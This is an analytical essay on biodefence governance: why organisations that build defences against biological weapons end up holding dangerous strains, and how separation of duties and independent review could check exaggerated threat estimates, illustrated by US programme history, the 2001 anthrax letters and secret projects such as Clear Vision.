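# Separation of duties and independent verification when one organisation both builds defences and holds weapon designs

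## Why defenders end up holding weapon designs

Organisations that build defences against catastrophic weapons often have to keep the weapons themselves, or the knowledge of how to make them. For example, a laboratory developing an anthrax vaccine for use after a deliberate attack cannot test it in the usual way, by vaccinating people and waiting to see who falls ill, because too few people catch the disease naturally and exposing volunteers on purpose would be unethical. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Animal Rule Information* says the agency may approve such products based on well-controlled animal studies, if the results make a benefit to humans reasonably likely. An FDA *Concept Paper* on these studies adds that the microbe in the animal tests should be identical to the one that causes the human disease. The vaccine laboratory therefore keeps a stock of the dangerous strain,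 grows it and infects animals with it, as a weapons laboratory would.

The strain is a dangerous design, meaning information or material that is enough, or nearly enough, to make a weapon. A genetic sequence, a warhead drawing and a working software attack also count. The vaccine is a countermeasure, which is anything that reduces the harm a weapon does, such as a detector, a filter or a software patch. An organisation that develops countermeasures and also holds the dangerous design is a dual-role organisation, and outsiders have reasons to worry about it. It may exaggerate the threat that justifies its budget, or rate its own defence too generously. Someone may steal or leak the design, and other states may suspect that the organisation wants the weapon.

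The usual remedies are separation of duties and independent verification. Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no single person or body can complete or conceal a harmful action alone. Independent verification means checking by a body that the organisation does not choose, pay, direct or dismiss. Both raise the question of which parts of defensive work require the weapon design. The officials who first argued for studying biological weapons in order to defend against them did not consider this question.

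### The argument of 1942

In October 1941 the US Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, acting on a directive from President Roosevelt, asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess what was known about biological warfare. The Academy's committee had the defensive task of investigating whether enemies could use biological agents against people, farms and livestock (National Academy of Sciences, *Committees on Biological Warfare 1941-1948*, 2001). It reported in February 1942, and its central presumption was that "preparation for defense necessitates a knowledge of the offense" (quoted in Okutani, *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC*, 2007). The committee added that careful investigation had to supply whatever knowledge experience could not.

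In November 1942 the bacteriologist Paul Fildes passed on the British government's stronger view that "a study of offense is an essential preliminary to the study of defense", and that offensive studies had no value until they reached "a stage of complete realism".

A defender has to prepare for what an attacker would use. The United States had no experience of germ attacks to learn from, and its intelligence services knew little about German or Japanese work, so its own laboratories were its main source of knowledge. Without solid evidence about the enemy, the Allies also assumed that their opponents had already done whatever was technically possible, and so overestimated German work in particular.

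Within fifteen months, the subject moved from what an enemy might do to what weapons the United States might use. The committee's appendices surveyed the microbes that could serve as weapons and possible ways to use them, and its report recommended that a civilian agency study both defence and offence. The government set up that agency, the War Research Service, later in 1942. By January 1943 a second Academy committee was advising it on finding and developing agents suitable for biological warfare.

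Officials anticipated this in a 1942 letter, later quoted in a Department of the Army document. The writer accepted that the work would produce knowledge of offensive possibilities, since nobody could prepare a proper defence without thoroughly studying the means of offence. The writer also thought a civilian agency would help keep the public from suspecting that the War Department meant to use the weapon, and in the same passage declined to rule out American reprisals. When the wartime programme became public in January 1946, the newspaper report *Offensive-Defensive Study Of Disease Germs For Use In War* described its products as defence measures that could serve as offensive weapons if necessary.

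The argument combines a modest claim, that a defender must understand the threat and probably hold the agent, with a much larger one, that the defender must work out the attack in full before starting on the defence. Okutani's history supports the modest claim and gives good reason to doubt the larger one. The only successful vaccine that the American programme developed and produced during the war, jointly with Canada, was for rinderpest, a cattle disease. The researchers needed the virus to make the vaccine, but they began with the vaccine and did no modelling of the virus as a weapon. Within two years they had a plant, a stockpile of at least 5,000 doses and an improved vaccine that was quicker to make and quicker to take effect. No one considered asking for a study of the virus's offensive potential until then.

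Studying offence did not reliably produce defences either. By 1969, after more than two decades of offensive work, the United States had over a thousand pounds of dry, lethal agent for use against people, but only two vaccines that experts considered both safe and effective against the various forms of the diseases they targeted, anthrax and tularemia (a bacterial disease).

President Nixon ended the offensive programme that year, and the Army's medical research institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland carried on with vaccines and treatments. Its scientists still grew dangerous agents, tested whether the agents could infect through the air and measured lethal doses in animals, but mostly with a particular treatment in mind. The defensive programme's rules never allowed them to develop a more virulent strain. Their work with Argentine researchers produced a vaccine against Argentine haemorrhagic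 fever.

Critics thought this programme was poorly focused and unready for the new threats that biotechnology was making possible. They may have been right. The Soviet Union was expanding its weapons programme in the same years, and Okutani could not tell from public documents whether the American defences had kept up.

### Purpose and quantity

Nixon kept the reasoning of 1942 when he renounced biological weapons. In his decision memorandum of November 1969, he confined American work to defence but added that this "does not preclude research into the offensive aspects" of biological agents where defenders need it to decide what measures to take. Leitenberg concludes in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* that "offensive" research remained permissible for the United States.

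International law similarly leaves room for defensive work. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans biological weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). Under Article I, each member state undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents and toxins whose types and quantities "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same undertaking covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

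*The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes the ban on agents as "not absolute". No microbe is illegal in itself, because legality depends on purpose, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. A few vials of anthrax for testing a vaccine are lawful, but a tonne would be very hard to justify. The ban on delivery equipment has no matching exception for protective work, but the word "designed" makes it depend on purpose too. The United States once argued that this ban covers only items whose design shows that they could have no use other than the forbidden one, or that their makers intended them for it. The ICRC notes that few items would meet that standard.

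A test of purpose suits vaccine laboratories but leaves much undefined. The treaty sets no permissible quantity and has no inspectorate to consult about one. Article I does not mention research. A British draft of July 1969 would have banned research aimed at producing the forbidden agents, but the American and Soviet diplomats who wrote the final text left the word out. Leitenberg adds that governments have never agreed where research ends and development begins, or how much testing a defensive programme may do. The United States has considered it permissible to develop an individual munition to test it for defensive purposes.

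The remaining possible distinction is intent. In 1970 Leitenberg studied whether any features of the work itself distinguished offensive from defensive research. He concluded that one could perhaps tell them apart, but he rightly called the reasoning circular because the judgement depended largely on what one already knew or suspected about the national programme around the work.

In 2001 a campaign group, the Sunshine Project, accused the German armed forces' medical laboratories of moving from defensive to offensive work, partly because one of them held a tularemia strain with genes for antibiotic resistance. The genes were ordinary markers for cloning experiments, and were already in the strain when it came from a Swedish defence laboratory. Someone who found this drug-resistant pathogen in a military laboratory would have needed to know why the genes were there to see that the intent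 was harmless.

### Four duties

Defensive research involves four duties: keeping the dangerous design, building the countermeasure, testing it against the design, and judging whether the work is necessary and lawful. One organisation may perform all four, but they require different knowledge.

A custodian keeps the design and controls access to it. The custodian needs an accurate record of what is in the store, how much there is, who has taken some out and what became of it. This does not require knowing how a vaccine works or, if the design is a sealed sample or an encrypted file, understanding the contents.

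Defenders have to know how a weapon does harm in enough detail to stop it. Vaccine developers need to know what the immune system can recognise in the microbe, and people writing a software patch need to know which flaw the attack exploits. They often don't need the whole design. The Fort Detrick programme, for example, used genetic engineering to make less virulent strains, which were safer to handle and might be useful in developing vaccines.

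Testers need the real agent, because a defence that stops a weakened substitute may fail against the original. The FDA's *Concept Paper* also lists the purity of the preparation and the route and amount of exposure among the things to establish. Testers don't need to know how anyone made the vaccine, but they do learn where the defence fails, which would also be useful to an attacker. For this reason, the US Department of Homeland Security can classify research results that reveal a vulnerability.

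Reviewers need to know why the work is being done and on what scale. Okutani reproduces the forms that the department used for its biodefence projects in the 2000s, including those of its National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC), which studies biological threats. Each project leader submitted a summary giving the rationale, the objective, the agents and any equipment for dispersing them, and then answered twenty-two questions. Seven asked about research of special concern, such as work intended to make an agent more harmful, seven about the project's purpose, four about facilities and equipment, and two about the agents. The other two came from the wording of Article I.

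A reviewer can go through all this without holding the strain or reading its sequence, but will find it harder to judge from a form whether the work is necessary. The summary had to describe the specific foreign threat or American vulnerability behind the project and state whether the claim rested on intelligence. To check such a claim, a reviewer needs access to that intelligence. It is a separate secret from the design and may be just as closely guarded.

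Organisations tend to combine the four duties because it is convenient. The people who made the vaccine have good ideas about how to challenge it, the strain is already in the building, and each extra reviewer is another person who knows about the project.

### The same problem in a technology nobody has built

The pattern also appears in forecasts. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) described assemblers, hypothetical molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He feared that someone would eventually make dangerous self-copying machines, or replicators, by accident or on purpose. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later survey of the field, credits the book with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular-scale replicators.

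Drexler's long-term safeguard was the active shield, an automated defence made of machines that would hunt dangerous replicators much as white blood cells hunt bacteria. A shield would have to cope with every threat an intelligent opponent could build, so its designers would have to invent those threats themselves. Drexler wrote that developing a shield would be like "running both sides of an arms race on a laboratory scale", which is much the same as what Fildes had asked for.

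Drexler wanted to confine this arms race to sealed assembler laboratories. The one he describes is about the size of a thumb, with a working space at its centre no wider than a human hair. Layers of sensors surround the space, along with a charge that would burn everything inside if anyone tried to break in. Engineers and hobbyists outside would direct the work by computer, pitting replicators against shields. Promising shields would go on to trials in Earthlike environments in space. Other useful inventions could leave the laboratory after a public safety review and be made by "limited" assemblers, which make only what their programs allow.

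This arrangement is thoughtful but has a gap. As Drexler intended, the walls keep machines in and let information out, and that information can include a dangerous design, such as the plan for a working replicator. The plan stays harmless only while nobody outside has an unrestricted assembler to build it with. Drexler proposed keeping the method for making assemblers secret by destroying the records of how the first ones were made and, if possible, by developing them so that no one knew more than a small fraction of the whole. He conceded that such measures could only delay the danger.

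He was definite that the cooperating democracies should keep a lead comfortable enough to let them proceed with caution. They should work through institutions as open as their mission allowed, and should offer the Soviet Union a part. He did not think a ban would work, because ordinary inspection could not find microscopic replicators or intangible AI software. Verifying a ban would require each side's experts to be constantly present in the other's laboratories. He was more hopeful about inspecting defences. He suggested that other nations could examine key designs, components and production steps for a shield against missiles in space, to satisfy themselves about what the system would not do. He argued that the builders need not give away all the technology, because "know-what isn't the same as know-how".

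Nobody has built an assembler. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* lists the physicist Richard Jones, the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley and the Royal Society among Drexler's critics, and reports his reply that they misunderstood his work. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, later moved towards discouraging self-replicating machines. In *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, a member of the institute recalls that the inventor Ray Kurzweil objected to this over dinner. Kurzweil thought the change was largely political, and that people would still need self-replicating assemblers to defend against malevolent ones.

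## How the double role distorts an organisation's judgement

Kurzweil's objection, like the argument of 1942, depends on how likely it is that somebody will build the weapon. In a dual-role organisation, the people who estimate that likelihood often owe their budgets and careers to the threat. This can affect their judgement even if they are honest. Intelligence about secret weapons is usually thin, so several estimates are defensible, and the organisation can settle on a high one.

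### Estimating the threat

Okutani traces the wartime overestimate of German work to a gap in the 1942 assessment. After the National Academy's committee decided that biological warfare was probable, planners stopped estimating how likely an enemy was to use it and concentrated on what it could do. An intelligence estimate of January 1944 called it "safe to assume" that the Germans had made much further advances with anthrax and had developed better bombs to spread it. Germany had no such programme. Japan had one, but it was dropping plague-infested fleas, not developing the anthrax bombs the Allies expected. By the end of the war the United States had spent over $44 million on its own programme, about $500 million in 2006 prices.

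The decisions made after 1945 are harder to excuse than the wartime overestimates, which any planner with so little intelligence might have made. Many of the scientists advising the programme wanted to close it or confine it to medical defence, but the Army's Chemical Warfare Service pressed for expansion. In 1949 a new committee again presumed that the United States might be behind, though it mainly recommended better medical and civil defences. A year later the military decided to deter attacks with biological weapons of its own. Nobody studied this strategy systematically until 1969, when analysts found it flawed. By then the arsenal included over 150,000 pounds of anti-crop agent. The country still had few usable medical defences and no emergency preparations for civilians, although hundreds of tests had shown how vulnerable its cities were.

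Governments have also missed real threats. The Soviet Union began violating the BWC in 1975, with the largest covert biological weapons programme in history, but this was not discovered until 1989–1992, according to *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005). Any remedy for exaggeration therefore has to avoid making defenders complacent.

In the 2000s the United States made threat estimates an official basis for funding. The Department of Homeland Security finished its first bioterrorism risk assessment, a ranking of 28 human pathogens, in January 2006. The threat assessment, in Okutani's words, "drives the funding for countermeasures". Battelle, a research contractor, carried out the work, and that December it won the contract to run NBACC's new laboratory, which does research to fill the gaps that the assessment identifies. Congress's auditors, the GAO,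 found in *Biodefense* (2017) that the laboratory's research agenda still came mainly from gaps in the department's own assessment. Officials gave most weight to agents with high estimated impact and very uncertain data.

It makes sense to study agents that are both dangerous and poorly understood, but this rule also creates an incentive to raise alarm, because only agents that look frightening and mysterious bring in research money. One of NBACC's centres also helped decide which agents counted as "material threats" for Project BioShield, the federal scheme for buying countermeasures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007).

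Public forecasts in these years were often alarming. In January 2005 the Senate majority leader, Bill Frist, predicted "an inevitable bio-terror attack" within ten years. A US commission thought it very likely that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013, and considered a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one (Suk, Zmorzynska and colleagues, 2011, *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion*). The commission expected an attack that would change the character of life in the world's democracies. No such attack had happened by either date.

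Critics had objected to such forecasts at the time. *Biological Threats* (2010), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, criticised many exercises for using unrealistic figures for how diseases behave and ignoring how hard it is to organise an attack. Leitenberg examined the two most serious terrorist efforts to develop biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had spent four years trying without obtaining a virulent strain. Al-Qaida had apparently not begun laboratory work when American forces occupied Afghanistan. According to the foreword to Leitenberg's study, the federal government spent almost $30 billion against the threat in four years with virtually no threat analysis.

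In *Bioweapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2005), a review of an earlier book by Leitenberg, Alan Pearson found that most public assessments assumed an attack was certain at some unspecified time. He also thought Leitenberg relied too heavily on a short record of past attempts, and that the risk, though probably low, might be higher than Leitenberg believed.

All this is good evidence that Americans overestimated the threat, but weaker evidence that the double role was to blame, since Frist and the commission did not run laboratories. The laboratories and their sponsors had an incentive to give high estimates, but outsiders can rarely show that this incentive changed a particular estimate, partly because the government keeps the detailed assessments secret.

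### Grading the defence

The choice of strain, dose and route of exposure strongly influences a test's result, and builders tend to choose the attack they had in mind when they designed the defence. Tucker, in *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004), warns of "mirror-imaging", the belief that an adversary would approach a technical problem just as the analyst would. He was writing about predicting new weapons, but the same habit can make a test misleading, because a vaccine that does well against the attack its makers imagined may fail against a different one.

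The Department of Homeland Security had a similar difficulty checking its own forecasts. Okutani notes that it had not compared its risk model with known events, such as the efforts of Aum Shinrikyo or of the Rajneesh cult, which contaminated restaurant food in Oregon in 1984. The department submitted its method to a National Academies panel, but the panel's mandate did not cover the findings, so the department had no outside assessment of whether its ranking of threats was right.

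Funding agencies also judge whether the research they pay for is too dangerous. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014) describes how few worrying experiments anyone had identified after the multi-billion-dollar growth in American biodefence research. The head of the institute that distributed much of the money reportedly said that, in recent decades, the National Institutes of Health had never concluded in hindsight that it should not have funded or published a project. The agency may have chosen well every time, but a funder reluctant to find fault with its own decisions would have the same record.

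An outside examiner helps, but a frightening threat can affect the examiner's judgement too. In 2001 the FDA was holding the military's anthrax vaccine to a potency standard that its manufacturer could not meet, and Army researchers were spending increasing time helping the company to pass. Within a few months of the anthrax letters that autumn, the FDA approved the vaccine even though it still fell short of the original standard, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). That may have been a reasonable choice in an emergency, when a weaker vaccine could be better than none, but it also means that a regulator can approve a defence because the threat has grown, even if the defence has not improved.

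### Looking for new threats

Threat characterisation is laboratory or modelling work that guides defence by measuring how dangerous a possible weapon would be. An enemy's programme limits what researchers need to make if they start from the weapons it has, but not if they start from what biology might permit. Okutani points out that researchers could in principle test many enhanced microbes that no terrorist could or would try to make. By assuming that others have had the same idea, defenders may "expand the threat space", as Okutani believes the United States did during and after the Second World War.

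Tucker feared a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which defenders invent a pathogen to prepare for it and then lose control of the pathogen or the knowledge behind it. He thought this would most likely happen through a trusted insider, because a culture fits in a small plastic vial and even good background checks miss some people. He also thought terrorists were years away from the advanced techniques officials wanted to study.

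Tucker quotes a partial answer from Colonel Gerald Parker, a Homeland Security official. Parker said NBACC would not make organisms more harmful for "what-if" studies, but might have to examine such a change if validated information suggested that somebody had already made it. The 2006 risk assessment came close to following this rule. Its one enhanced agent was a drug-resistant bacterium, and there was evidence that such a strain already existed. But the department planned to add more enhanced agents to later assessments, including microbes that someone might build from scratch. These were plans for modelling, but laboratory projects came from the gaps that modelling revealed. By 2007 NBACC had spent the vast majority of its research budget on traditional agents. Tucker's warning was therefore about where the programme might go, and the public record does not show that NBACC had created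 a new threat.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and to news organisations in New York and Florida. The notes had the date of the 11 September attacks on them and slogans that seemed to come from Islamist extremists. At least 22 people developed anthrax, and five of them died: a photo editor, two postal workers, a hospital employee and a 94-year-old woman. Ten thousand others took antibiotics as a precaution. Two mail-processing centres closed, one for more than two years and the other for more than three.

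The anthrax bacteria belonged to the Ames strain, which came from a dead cow in Texas in 1981. The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), which carried on the defensive programme at Fort Detrick after 1969, received the strain that year and later shared it with other laboratories. Investigators first focused on Steven Hatfill, a former USAMRIID researcher, but eventually cleared him. In 2007 they concluded from genetic tests that the spores descended from those in a single flask at the institute, labelled RMR-1029. Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than twenty years, had created and maintained the flask's contents.

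The rest of the Department of Justice's case against Ivins was circumstantial. In the days before each mailing he had worked alone in the laboratory late at night, which he did not usually do, and he could not give investigators a convincing reason. He had the necessary skills. Investigators considered the flask samples he gave them questionable, and he had tried to direct suspicion at colleagues. Post offices around his home had sold envelopes from the same batch as those used in the attacks. He had a habit of driving long distances to post letters and parcels under false names. The letters came from a postbox in Princeton, outside an office building that housed a branch of a student sorority he had long been obsessed with. The department also cited his history of mental illness, and said it had investigated and ruled out everyone else with access to the flask.

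Ivins's alleged motive was to save his work. By September 2001 the institute was down to its last approved lot of the existing vaccine, which critics were blaming for illnesses among veterans of the 1991 Gulf War. Without up-to-date vaccinations, Ivins would soon have been unable to enter the anthrax laboratory. A newer vaccine was also in trouble, and managers were considering moving him to research on glanders, another bacterial disease. A manager recalled him protesting, "I am an anthrax researcher! This is what I do." After the attacks, the department said, the programme was "suddenly rejuvenated".

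Ivins died on 29 July 2008 after taking an overdose, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so the case never went to trial. When the government closed the case in 2010, his lawyer, Paul Kemp, told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*) that there was "absolutely no evidence he did anything". Representative Rush Holt, from the New Jersey district where the letters were posted, doubted that the evidence would stand up in court.

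The FBI had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review its science. *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with descent from the flask but did not prove it, and the Department of Justice had stated the link too strongly. Some of the shared mutations might have arisen independently, and the investigators had not rigorously explored that possibility. The committee also could not determine how skilled the culprit must have been. Preparing the spores might have taken anything from two or three days to several months. These uncertainties weakened the department's claim that only a very small group could have done it.

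The committee did not review the police evidence and gave no opinion on anyone's guilt. The case against Ivins is substantial but unproven, and the motive is among its less certain parts. His emails show that he was under severe strain and that his programme was in trouble. The programme's later recovery does not prove that he attacked anyone to save it.

The institute's arrangements were poor whether or not Ivins was guilty. He made the spores, kept the record of who received them and could work with them alone at night. He also supplied the sample that investigators needed for comparison. According to the Department of Justice, he entered one shipment in the record more than three years after sending it. Because he held all these duties, investigators had to use door records, notebooks and interviews to reconstruct what an independently kept log could have recorded, and an innocent custodian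 would also have had trouble clearing his name.

The anthrax letters brought far more money and people into the field. Civilian biodefence spending rose from $414 million at the time of the letters to a request of about $7.6 billion for 2005, by Tucker's figures, though the 11 September attacks also drove the increase. By 2008 the government had approved more than 7,200 researchers to work with anthrax. Harris (2008), writing in the New York Times after the government named Ivins, warned that the programme "risks creating the very threat it is meant to fight". If the government was right about Ivins, the response to an insider's attack greatly increased the number of people with access to anthrax.

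### A test for holding a design

A simple calculation shows how these distortions can affect the decision to hold a dangerous design. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon.

Let q be the yearly chance that an adversary uses the weapon. Let d be the share of the resulting loss that only a defence based on the design would avert. Let x be the amount by which the organisation's holding the design raises the yearly chance that it escapes or somebody misuses it. Count the loss from one attack, without the design-based defence, as 1.

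An organisation that does not hold the design faces an expected yearly loss of q. Holding it reduces the loss from each attack to 1 − d, but raises the yearly chance of an attack to about q + x. The expected loss is then (q + x) × (1 − d). Holding the design pays if this is less than q, which simplifies to:

q × d > x × (1 − d)

The left side is the loss the better defence prevents. The right side is the loss the organisation adds by holding the design, after allowing for the protection from its own defence.

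| Case | q | d | x | Loss averted | Loss added | Hold the design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's estimates | 1% | 0.3 | 0.2% | 0.30% | 0.14% | Yes |
| Attack one-fifth as likely | 0.2% | 0.3 | 0.2% | 0.06% | 0.14% | No |
| Defence one-third as useful | 1% | 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.10% | 0.18% | No |
| All three estimates moderately wrong | 0.6% | 0.2 | 0.3% | 0.12% | 0.24% | No |

In the second case, exaggerating the threat fivefold is enough to reverse the decision. The last case is more worrying because none of its three errors would change the decision alone, but together they do, and all of them favour holding the design. In a dual-role organisation, the threat assessors supply q, the people testing the defence supply d and the custodian supplies x. All three have reason to err in favour of continuing the programme.

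Outsiders cannot look up better numbers. Crystal Boddie and colleagues asked 59 experts about the risks of biological weapons and got widely differing answers, according to Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat*. A confident forecast can also make the rest of the calculation irrelevant. If Frist's "inevitable" meant a 90% chance over ten years, q would be about 20% a year. With d at 0.3, holding the design would pass the test even if the design escaped once every twelve years. Frist was talking about bioterrorism in general, so the figure for any single agent should be much lower, but an organisation can easily blur that difference in a budget request.

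The test leaves out some costs of holding a design. It assumes the defence works equally well against a stolen copy, although an insider may know its weaknesses. It also treats q as fixed, but foreign governments may react to secret research by starting their own. On the other hand, if many laboratories already hold the same strain, one more may add little to x.

### The cost of not knowing

Petro and Carus (2005), in *Biological threat characterization research*, argue that defenders need to test threats because ignorance also carries risks. Threat assessments are often unclear or late, while advances in biology keep lengthening the list of possible weapons. A government cannot prepare for all of them, so it needs to find out which are real and which matter most, ideally from data on the actual hazards. In their view, threat characterisation corrects exaggerated assessments. Without it,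 a government may spend heavily on defences against a microbe that would make a poor weapon and neglect a more effective one.

There is some evidence for this. Okutani reports that when NBACC's analysts looked for scientific support for each claim in their assessment, they found no published basis for some things that experts accepted as true. In another case, officials learned of a threat to the water supply and dealt with it by making a simple change to official standards, without publicising the weakness. GAO found that NBACC's research had updated the department's data on eight agents since 2010.

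Laboratory work can correct d and the estimate of how much harm an attack would do. It can help with q only by showing that a weapon is harder or easier to make than people thought. Whether anybody wants to use it depends on the adversary. Engineers developed the department's method largely for mechanical systems, and Okutani doubts that it suits terrorists' intentions at all. The department sensibly ran its model twice, once with intelligence about terrorists and once assuming they could obtain every agent. Comparing the runs showed how much the ranking depended on the intelligence, but not whether the intelligence was right.

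Petro and Carus accept that such research needs strict rules to keep it legal, and the department reviews its own projects for compliance with the BWC. Their case for measuring threats is persuasive, but it does not require the people who estimate the threat and build the defence to do the measuring. Pearson, in Issues in Science and Technology, would limit threat research to the most critical gaps in knowledge. At NBACC, the department identified those gaps itself, and its programme depended on them.

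## Why other states distrust secret defence research

Secret defensive work can increase the threat that justifies it. If a government learns that a rival is secretly studying dangerous agents, and concludes that the rival means to use them, it may start a weapons programme. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states less secure and lead them to respond. Koblentz (2004), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, warned that the growth of biodefence could have this effect, because governments with poor intelligence tend to plan for the worst. Tucker thought that a rival's response might begin as defence and gather enough momentum to become offensive.

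Even a vaccine can look threatening, because an army that plans to spread a disease will want to protect its own soldiers first. According to Enemark's *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, the US military became more worried about an Iraqi anthrax attack before the 1991 Gulf War, after finding anthrax antibodies in captured Iraqi soldiers. A few years later the Pentagon decided to vaccinate all its own troops against anthrax.

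### Reading intent from outside

Sometimes the same experiment can serve either offence or defence. Ken Alibek, a senior official of the Soviet weapons programme who defected, told the US Senate that scientists at Vector, a Russian virology institute, had combined genes from two viruses as a step towards a smallpox weapon. Vector's officials admitted the experiment but said they were trying to make a vaccine. In *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, Leitenberg notes that a US Army researcher at USAMRIID did closely related vaccine work with the same strain of one of the viruses. Alibek stood by his claim because he had been inside the programme and said he knew the vaccine was a cover story. An outsider with only the two accounts could not have told which was true.

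In 1993 a US military intelligence centre listed about forty features for distinguishing a weapons facility from a legitimate one, including military funding, tight security, dangerous strains and air systems that keep microbes in. Leitenberg thought the list separated weapons plants from drug factories reasonably well. But a defensive laboratory would have many of the same features, and USAMRIID has most of those just mentioned.

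David Huxsoll, who commanded USAMRIID, told Congress in 1989 that defensive and offensive biological work diverge after the basic research. He said that vaccine developers weaken or kill the microbe, while weapon-makers try to make it more harmful, keep it stable, produce it in enormous quantities and find ways to spread it, all of which the BWC prohibited. Outsiders could have used this distinction to recognise weapons work if defenders had not also done some of what he attributed to weapon-makers.

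### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

In *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (New York Times, 4 September 2001), Miller, Engelberg and Broad disclosed three secret American projects that came close to Huxsoll's line or crossed it.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran the first, Clear Vision, from 1997 to 2000. It had reports that at least one country was trying to buy a small Soviet-designed germ bomb, and it wanted to know how much damage the bomb could do. After its spies failed to find or buy one, the agency had a replica built and tested at Battelle, the contractor that later ran the Department of Homeland Security's laboratory, NBACC. The tests used harmless substitutes for germs. Intelligence officials said the replica lacked a fuse and other parts it would have needed to work as a weapon.

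In Bacchus, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency set out to learn whether terrorists or a hostile state could build a germ factory from commercial equipment without anyone noticing, and whether such a plant gave off signs that intelligence agencies could detect. Its staff built a small plant in the Nevada desert, for about $1.6 million according to Koblentz, and made only harmless substitutes there.

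The dispute was about one part of Jefferson, a Pentagon project on surprise threats. In 1997 Russian scientists published a paper on a genetically modified anthrax strain that overcame Russia's vaccine in hamsters. American officials asked for a sample to test against their own, different vaccine, but never received it. The CIA drew up plans to recreate the strain, then hesitated because it had no specific report of anyone turning it into a weapon. Leitenberg says USAMRIID had already declined to repeat the work because it might infringe the BWC. In 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency took over the plan.

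The Pentagon's spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, said the Americans had not made the strain by the time of the disclosure, though some later accounts imply that they had. In her briefing, which the State Department published (International Information Programs, *Transcript*, 2001), she said they planned to proceed once the reviews were complete. According to Leitenberg, the Defense Department gave its final approval in mid-October.

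Most of the lawyers who judged these projects lawful worked for the agencies that wanted them. CIA lawyers approved Clear Vision because its intent was defensive, and Pentagon lawyers approved the anthrax plan. The White House learned of Clear Vision only after it had begun. A White House lawyer then led a review by several departments, which also found no violation. Officials reopened the question after the tests but could not agree. A State Department official argued that the treaty's ban on weapons covered even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it. The Pentagon did not report the Nevada plant to the White House, and former officials said that nobody had briefed President Clinton on the programmes.

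The United States also left all three projects out of the biodefence declarations it sends to other BWC members each year. Tucker notes that it had long presented these declarations as a model for others. He thought the government was implying that they covered only the Defense Department, but two of the three projects belonged to that department's agencies. Leitenberg suggests that an agency with many other duties could also say the form did not apply to it, because the form asks about facilities that devote a "substantial proportion" of their resources to biodefence. He also found other omissions, including large chambers for testing how germs spread through the air.

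### The legal dispute

Officials defended the programmes by pointing to their purpose. Clarke said the BWC allows work that is "purely defensive in nature" and small quantities of a known agent for study. The White House said the research fully complied with the treaty. American law partly supported them, because the statute that makes biological weapons a crime exempts delivery systems, as well as germs, if they are for protective or other peaceful purposes.

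The treaty has no such defensive exemption for delivery systems, and Enemark bases his case against Clear Vision on that difference. In his view, the word "designed" in the ban on delivery equipment refers to how the object is engineered, not to its owner's intentions. A rifle used to stir paint was still designed to fire bullets. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the BWC, explained that the wording was strict because if states could build delivery devices for defence, they could develop every component of a weapon in the name of defence.

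Enemark considered Bacchus questionable. He found the anthrax plan the easiest of the three to justify because it would copy a strain that someone else had already described. He was much less willing to accept creating new pathogens solely because a defender had imagined them.

Leonard's own position was less severe than critics made it sound. He told the New York Times that research on microbes or munitions could be justified, depending on the details, and that the secret work as described to him was "foolish, but not illegal". He objected mainly to the secrecy. By 2004 he was more worried. That February, the deputy director of NBACC summarised its planned tasks in a talk as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Leitenberg, Leonard and Spertzel (2004) responded with the commentary *Biodefense crossing the line*. Richard Spertzel had worked at USAMRIID and then for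 the United Nations commission that inspected Iraq's weapons.

The critics' reading of the treaty is more convincing in the case of Clear Vision, though it is arguable whether the CIA had built a weapon, because parts were missing. They are less convincing on the anthrax plan, because a government that is vaccinating its whole army has a good reason to test whether the vaccine works against a published strain. But a foreign government could not read the lawyers' opinions or check the intent on which those opinions relied.

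The United States was suspicious of similar work in other countries. In 2005 the State Department accused China of keeping parts of an offensive programme. Its evidence, which Enemark quotes, included openly published studies of airborne bacteria and viruses by Chinese military scientists. Officials in Washington conceded to the New York Times that they would have protested loudly if a country they suspected had run the three American projects.

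The foreign reaction was nevertheless mild. Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* reports that European governments said nothing in public. One European official complained privately that the projects would make it "much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate biodefence. Germany and Australia defended the Americans at the treaty talks in Geneva, and only Iran and China offered even indirect criticism. A week after the story appeared, the attacks of 11 September pushed it out of the news.

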